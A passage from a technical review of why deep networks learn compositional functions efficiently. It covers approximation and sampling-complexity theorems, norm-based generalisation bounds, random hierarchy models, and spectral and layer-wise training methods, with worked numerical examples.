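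A single percentage of weights kept cannot confirm the prediction that the number of weights per row stays about the same as layers get wider. Keeping 1% leaves about 41 weights per row in a layer of width 4,096 and about 164 in a layer of width 16,384. The prediction also does not follow from the circuit theorem. A unit that adds 4,096 inputs is not sparse, but a 12-level tree of 4,095 two-input additions computes the same function. The theorem guarantees that the sparse tree exists, but a trained network could still use the dense unit.

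The theorems support the second view better. Compositional sparsity is a good explanation of why small networks can exist, but predicting a rate also requires conditions on the number of levels, the smoothness of the components, and how errors grow from one level to the next.

### Evidence from natural data

The evidence on whether natural tasks meet these further conditions is mostly indirect so far. Schmidt-Hieber's regression paper says only that it is "conceivable" that many tasks on which networks do well have a hidden hierarchy with small t_i. Poggio and Fraser point to the visual hierarchy of edges, corners and objects, and to the success of convolutional networks. We would expect this success if images have local structure, but it does not show how smooth the local functions are or how many levels they form.

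Danhofer and colleagues argue that in language, each word depends mainly on a few earlier words. They cite findings that attention, the mechanism by which transformers select earlier words, is naturally sparse. They also cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first represented "Texas" internally and then produced "Austin", so it combined two simpler steps instead of recalling a memorised answer.

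These findings concern the computations of trained networks. They make it plausible that the tasks themselves decompose in a similar way, but when a task has many possible decompositions, a network can also impose its own. None of these works estimates the component dimensions t_i or smoothnesses β_i for a natural dataset, which we would need to calculate a rate and compare it with observed errors.

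Danhofer and colleagues discuss two other structures that could explain the success of deep networks: data that lie near a low-dimensional surface, and multi-index models. Both are also compositions, since they reduce the input to a few numbers and then apply a function to those numbers. The surface explanation requires an easily learned map from the data to a few coordinates, and Danhofer and colleagues note that natural data often depart from the smooth surfaces that theorists study. In a multi-index model, the reduction is linear and the learner has to find the right directions. Showing that one of these models fits well would be more informative than showing compositional sparsity in general, because each specifies which part of the function is hard.

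## Whether training finds these networks

The regression theorems describe the network with the smallest training error. The term Δ_n represents any shortfall of real training, but the theorems don't estimate it. In practice, the data may not contain enough information to identify a good network, in which case no training method can succeed. Even if they do, gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training error, may fail to find a good network.

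### What point samples can reveal

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, ask how much data it takes to recover a function when all we know is that small networks approximate it well. A function f on [0,1]^d belongs to their class with rate α > 0 if, for every n, some ReLU network with at most n nonzero weights approximates f with a uniform error of at most n^(-α). They also limit the number of layers and the size of the weights. The learner sees exact values of f at m points and may use any method to approximate f from them, so the results cover both gradient descent and a perfect search for the best network.

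One might hope for an error of order m^(-α) from m samples. This works for polynomials, where about as many samples as coefficients are enough to reach the best possible rate. It fails for networks. Suppose that no weight exceeds 1 and that no network has more than ℓ layers, where ℓ counts affine maps and is at least 3. The best worst-case uniform error then falls like m^(-b), apart from factors smaller than any power of m, with

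b = (1/d) · α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋).

However fast the networks converge, b stays below 1/d. If the depth may grow without limit as n increases, b is 0.

Take d = 8, ℓ = 4 and α = 2. Ten weights are enough to approximate any function in the class to within 0.01. But b is 1/16, so a learner needs on the order of 10^32 samples to guarantee the same accuracy. Even as α tends to infinity, the number of samples stays above the order of 10^16. If the weights may grow in proportion to n, b falls to 1/32 and the learner needs even more samples.

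Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025), in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, give a short proof that no method can do better. Any m sample points in d dimensions leave gaps of width about m^(-1/d). For example, if we have a million samples in eight dimensions and pick a point at random, there is at least an even chance that every sample differs from it by more than 0.044 in some coordinate. If the target function is zero except for a spike inside such a gap, every sampled value is zero, so the learner cannot tell whether the spike points up, points down or is absent.

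The height of the spike depends on what the class allows. Let the spike have width w and height h. As long as n^(-α) is at least h, the zero network is accurate enough. Once n exceeds h^(-1/α), the network has to reproduce the spike, whose sides have a slope of about h/w. With n weights of size at most 1, the slope can reach order n^⌊ℓ/2⌋. Setting the two slopes equal at n = h^(-1/α) gives

h of order w^(α/(α + ⌊ℓ/2⌋)),

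and w = m^(-1/d) turns this into the formula for b.

The gap is much smaller for the root mean square error, because the spike fills only about 1/m of the cube. This adds 1/2 to the exponent, so Grohs and colleagues get an upper limit of 1/2 + b. In the example the limit is 9/16, so an error of 0.01 requires at least about 3,600 samples, ignoring constants. The earlier bound of Grohs and Voigtlaender allowed as few as 100. They also prove that some method comes arbitrarily close to the exponent 1/(2 + 2/α), here 1/3, so about a million samples are enough. Their proof does not show that this method runs fast.

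Grohs and colleagues extend the limit to neural operators, which predict a result from a whole function, such as the initial state of a physical system. The input then has infinitely many dimensions, and the term b disappears. The guaranteed root mean square error cannot fall faster than about m^(-1/2), and the uniform error does not fall like any power of m.

The phrase "theory-to-practice gap" comes from experiments by Adcock and Dexter. Grohs and Voigtlaender report that these experiments showed that common training algorithms generally do not reach the theoretical approximation rates. The sampling theorem implies that no algorithm can close this gap for the class as a whole.

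### Why compositional rates escape this limit

The eight-variable tree with smoothness 2 seems to contradict these results. A sparse network with S nonzero parameters approximates a tree function to within about 1/S, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the tree functions belong roughly to the class with α = 1 and growing depth. For that class, no learner can guarantee from m samples a uniform error that shrinks like a power of m. Yet a learner can estimate every tree function with a squared error of about n^(-2/3), even from n noisy samples.

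The main reason is that the tree functions are a small part of the approximation class and cannot contain the same hidden spikes. Suppose we change h_11 only inside a square of side 0.1. Out of a million uniformly distributed samples, about 10,000 have their first two coordinates in that square, while a box of side 0.1 in all eight variables contains 0.01 samples on average. The later functions cannot create tall, narrow spikes either, because their Hölder radius is fixed. With a Lipschitz constant of 2 at each of the three levels, f changes by at most 8w over a distance w.

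The choice of error also matters, because the regression theorems use the mean squared error. For α = 1 and depth growing logarithmically, Grohs and Voigtlaender place the best exponent for the root mean square error between 1/4 and 1/2. The regression rate for the tree, converted to a root mean square error, has exponent 1/3, which lies in this range, so the two results agree numerically.

The limits on the weights do not explain the difference. The sampling gap is present even when no weight exceeds 1, as in Schmidt-Hieber's networks, and Grohs and Voigtlaender note that it remains if one limits the sum of squared weights instead. The structure of the target helps the learner, but a fast approximation rate alone is not enough.

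### A norm bound that adds across levels

Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, study compositions with networks that have more parameters than data points. They treat a deep network as a chain of L shallow networks f_1, …, f_L, each with a wide hidden layer but only a few outputs. They call this an accordion network, because the layers are alternately wide and narrow. Let d_i be the number of outputs of f_i, let Lip(f_i) be its Lipschitz constant and let F(f_i) be its F_1-norm, which is essentially the variation norm used for shallow networks. Their measure of complexity is

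R = Lip(f_1) · … · Lip(f_L) · Σ_{i=1..L} (F(f_i)/Lip(f_i)) √(d_i + d_(i−1)).

If the training error is small enough, the squared error on new data is at most of order R/√n.

This formula multiplies the Lipschitz constants but adds the norms. The Frobenius bounds multiply the norms, so they can be far larger. Consider a zigzag on [0,1] with slopes 1 and −1 and about 100 changes of direction. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but its norm is of order 100 because each bend requires a unit. For a chain of three such functions, R is a few hundred, while the product of the norms is of order a million.

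Unnecessary levels also add little to R. If the network is deeper than the target, they can copy their inputs, and each copy adds a fixed amount. The product of Frobenius norms would instead grow exponentially with the number of copies, as in the earlier example of orthogonal matrices.

Their main theorem concerns a target whose component at level i has t_i variables and ν_i derivatives with bounded mean square (a Sobolev condition, similar to Hölder smoothness ν_i). The network that minimises the training error plus a multiple of R has a squared error of at most order

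n^(-2/(2+r)), where r is the largest of 2 and all the ratios (t_i + 3)/ν_i.

Without the 3 and the lower limit of 2, this would be the rate φ_n for Lipschitz components. For the eight-variable tree, r is 5/2 and the rate is n^(-4/9), so reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 32,000 samples, ignoring constants. The Frobenius bound gave 10^28 samples for the same error, and φ_n gives 1,000.

The theorem assumes exact observations, infinitely wide hidden layers and a trained network whose penalised error is within a constant factor of the minimum. Finding the minimum is NP-hard even for a shallow network with an F_1 penalty. The Lipschitz constants in R are also hard to compute. If we replace them with products of matrix norms, which are easier to penalise, the amounts by which the ratios exceed 2 add up across the levels, so for the tree r would rise from 5/2 to 7/2.

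### An experiment with two functions

Jacot and colleagues tested ordinary training on targets of the form h ∘ g, where g maps 15 inputs to 3 outputs and h maps those 3 to 20. Both are random functions drawn from Gaussian processes whose kernels set their smoothness, ν_g and ν_h, between 0.5 and 10. They trained networks on 100 to 50,000 points and tested them on 2,500 more.

The experiments compared four methods: a kernel method, a shallow network with 50,000 hidden units, an ordinary deep network with 12 layers of width 500, and an accordion network of the same depth whose layers alternate between 900 and 100 units. The ordinary deep network has more than two million weights, always far more than the number of data points. Training used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 3,600 passes through the data, with weight decay after the first 1,200. Training did not penalise R or the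 Lipschitz constants.

For each method and each pair of smoothnesses, they plotted the test error against n on logarithmic axes and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the exponent. The formula that best matched the exponents of the deep networks was

smallest of 1/2, 2ν_g/(2ν_g + 15) and 2ν_h/(2ν_h + 3).

The second and third terms are the exponents for learning g and h separately. The table below evaluates them for four cases. Its last column treats h ∘ g as a single function of 15 variables with the smoothness of its rougher component.

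| ν_g | ν_h | Exponent for g | Exponent for h | Formula for deep networks | One function of 15 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

By this formula, g is harder to learn than h when ν_g is less than 5ν_h, and easier when ν_g is greater. If g is rough and h is smooth, the compositional structure helps little, because the learner still has to estimate a rough function of 15 variables. The structure helps most when g is smooth and h is rough. In the third case, going from 100 to 50,000 points divides the error by about 4.7 at the compositional rate, but by about 1.5 at the rate for a single function.

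The experiments show the same pattern. Deep networks learned some compositional targets faster than the kernel method and the shallow network did. The gains over the shallow network were largest where h was hard to learn, and the exponents depended on which function was harder. This is good evidence that ordinary training can exploit a composition even when its parts aren't specified.

It is weaker evidence for the exact exponents, because Jacot and colleagues chose the formula after comparing several candidates with the results. The formula combines the limit of 1/2 from their upper bound with fractions that lack the additional 3, and they acknowledge that the measurements are too noisy to show whether either feature is real. The generalisation bound was about 10^7 times too large, although it fell with n at roughly the right rate.

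The targets were also drawn at random, so the experiment tests typical compositions, whereas a theorem about a whole Hölder class must also cover the worst ones.

### Compositions that give training no signal

Some compositions are easy to approximate and need little data, yet give no indication of their inner functions until all the levels are right. For example, let each input of the eight-variable tree be a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and let all seven functions be

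h(x, y) = x + y − 2xy.

When its inputs are bits, h returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The whole tree therefore computes parity, returning 1 if an odd number of the eight inputs are 1. Each component is a quadratic polynomial with Lipschitz constant 2 and lies in the Hölder ball with smoothness 2 and radius 7. The regression theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, so it guarantees the usual rate for the sparse network with the smallest training error.

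But even when seven of the inputs are known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In particular, the output of h_11 is uncorrelated with f. A method that tries to learn h_11 first, by testing which functions of x_1 and x_2 help to predict f, cannot identify it, because none of these functions helps.

Larger compositions can be much harder to learn. Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, points out that a circuit of simple functions can compute a cryptographic function, which is probably intractable to learn from its final outputs alone. The obstacle is search time, not the number of examples, as in the earlier discussion of learning circuits.

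Daniely avoids this obstacle by supplying intermediate labels. In his model, each example comes with yes-or-no answers to many questions, such as whether an image contains a curve, a wheel or a car. Each label is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k, for a fixed k, in either the input or simpler labels. The learner does not know which labels are simpler.

He trains a residual network one layer at a time by stochastic gradient descent. Each layer in such a network adds a correction to the output of the previous one. The first layer learns the simplest labels. The next layers make the predictions of these labels more confident, until they are reliable enough to serve as inputs for predicting the labels at the next level. The method works for hierarchies of any depth, including ones that compute every gate of a polynomial-size circuit.

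The number of examples needed is polynomial in the size of the problem but can be very large. With p labels, the error bound contains the factor p^(2k+1), which is 10^10 for 100 labels and k = 2. This result does not apply to the regression problem for compositional functions, where the training data include only the final value of f.

### Learning a random hierarchy level by level

Without intermediate labels, training has to find the inner functions some other way. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, prove that it can do so in random hierarchy models, a family of artificial languages that Cagnetta and colleagues introduced.

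The process that generates each example starts with a label, one of V symbols. It replaces the label with a string of s symbols, chosen at random from the m strings allowed for that label. It then replaces every symbol in the string in the same way, using new rules at each level, until there are L levels. The learner sees the final string of s^L symbols and the original label. No string can come from two different symbols, so someone who knew the rules could work back to the label. With s = 2 and L = 3, the structure is the eight-input tree.

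The learner is a convolutional network with one layer per level. It knows s, and therefore how to group the symbols, but not the rules. Training starts at the bottom and proceeds as follows:

1. Fit the layer to predict the label from the first group of s symbols alone. Since only the last, linear part of the layer has trainable weights, this is an ordinary regression problem, which gradient descent solves reliably.
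2. The fitted layer now estimates the probability of each label given the group. Two groups that can come from the same hidden symbol have the same probabilities, and groups from different symbols usually have different ones.
3. Apply the layer to every group, use the resulting lists of probabilities in place of the hidden symbols, and repeat the procedure one level up.

The differences in step 2 are smallest at the bottom, where they are of order m^(-L/2). An average over n examples has a random error of about 1/√n, so detecting differences this small takes on the order of m^L examples. Ren and colleagues prove that this many examples are enough, apart from factors polynomial in m, V, s and L, and that the width and the number of training steps are polynomial too.

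For shallow networks, Cagnetta and colleagues conjectured that the number is of order m^(s^L). With ten strings per symbol in the eight-input case, this is 10^8 instead of 1,000. Their conjecture rests on experiments and heuristic arguments. The theorem proves that the deep network succeeds, but the failure of shallow networks remains unproved.

Ren and colleagues draw a general principle from the proof. Learning one level at a time works if the lower-level parts are correlated with the final output, fitting that correlation does not lead the lower layers to imitate the higher-level functions, and the resulting fit is enough to tell the lower-level features apart. Parity does not meet the first condition. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may also succeed in other ways.

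Unlike normal practice, the procedure trains the layers separately, uses only the first group of symbols at each level and relies on an architecture that matches the tree. Discrete symbols also help, because small errors in the estimated probabilities do no harm as long as the groups remain distinguishable. A Hölder function of continuous inputs has no such clear boundaries between groups.

### Spectral methods for Gaussian inputs

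Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, consider continuous inputs, but with polynomial components. The input x consists of d independent standard normal numbers. The first level computes d^ρ quadratic features

h_i(x) = (xᵀA_i x − trace(A_i))/√2,

where each A_i is a random symmetric matrix. (They write ε for ρ.) The second level applies another random quadratic function to these features, and a function of one variable then gives the output y. In the simplest case this last function is the identity, and y is a polynomial of degree 4 in x.

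A kernel method does not adapt to the structure, so it needs on the order of d^4 samples to learn a polynomial of degree 4. Judging by parameter counts, a deep method could need far fewer. Each A_i has about d²/2 free entries, so learning d^ρ of them would take on the order of d^(2+ρ) samples. The second level adds only about d^(2ρ) parameters. For d = 100 and ρ = 1/2, there are ten features, and the estimates are 10^8 samples for the kernel method and 10^5 for the deep one.

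Their algorithm finds the features without gradient descent. For each example, it lists all the products x_i x_j, suitably centred, and forms the matrix of their pairwise products. It multiplies this matrix by the output y and averages over the examples. Directions unrelated to y mostly cancel, while the hidden features produce a few unusually large eigenvalues. The algorithm keeps the corresponding eigenvectors as estimates of the features, then repeats the step with these estimates as inputs.

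In simulations with d between 80 and 140 and ρ = 1/2, the error fell when n was near d^(5/2), as predicted. For d = 100 and a million samples, exactly ten eigenvalues were separated from the rest.

The advantage over kernels still depends on an unproved step. Tabanelli and colleagues show that the matrix contains the right signal along the true features when ρ is below 1/3, and that the second step works if the true features are known. They conjecture that the leading eigenvectors recover those features, and the simulations support this even outside the proved range.

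Results about gradient descent itself on deeper Gaussian targets are also incomplete. In 2025, Dandi, Pesce, Zdeborova and Krzakala introduced a class of hierarchical targets to study this problem. Tabanelli and colleagues credit them with showing that deep networks trained by gradient descent need drastically fewer samples than shallow ones. But Ren and colleagues describe the guarantee for targets with arbitrarily many levels as partial and conditional, covering only a weak form of recovery.

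### What gradient descent looks for first

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, connect these spectral methods to training. They start all the weights close to zero, with each layer's weights much smaller than those of the layer before, and train one layer at a time. Let z be the output of the previous layer for a given example, and let y be its label, centred so that the labels average to zero. Early in training, each step then changes a unit's weight vector w by approximately a fixed drift plus a multiple of Cw, where

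C = (1/n) Σ y z zᵀ,

and the sum runs over the training examples. Repeated steps amplify the eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, so gradient descent begins by doing roughly what the spectral algorithm does directly.

Neural Low-Degree Filtering replaces training with this calculation. It computes the leading eigenvectors of C, keeps a few of them, passes the result through a random nonlinear layer and repeats the process with the new outputs. Only the final linear layer needs fitting. In a test on separating pictures of animals from those of vehicles, the method had lower errors than layer-by-layer gradient descent when there were few images and few training steps. It may also describe later stages of training, or networks with ordinary starting weights, but this is a hypothesis.

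Dandi and colleagues conclude that a compositional target is efficient to learn if each stage is visible through low-degree correlations with the label, such as the average of y times a product of two current features. Their principle separates targets that the Hölder theorems treat alike. Write the eight random bits as 1 and −1 and compare

x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + x_5x_6 + x_7x_8 and x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5x_6x_7x_8.

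When y is the sum, the average of y x_1x_2 is 1, so the first pair appears in C immediately, as do the other three. When y is the product, which is parity again, the average of y x_ix_j is 0 for every pair, so C contains only noise.

After rescaling, both targets fit the same tree with smooth components, and the regression theorem guarantees the same rate of n^(-2/3), up to logarithms, for the best sparse network. But layer-by-layer training has an initial signal to learn from only when the target is the sum. Smoothness and component dimension alone therefore cannot guarantee that such training succeeds on a whole compositional Hölder class. The positive results so far concern discrete labels, artificial languages and random polynomials of Gaussian inputs.
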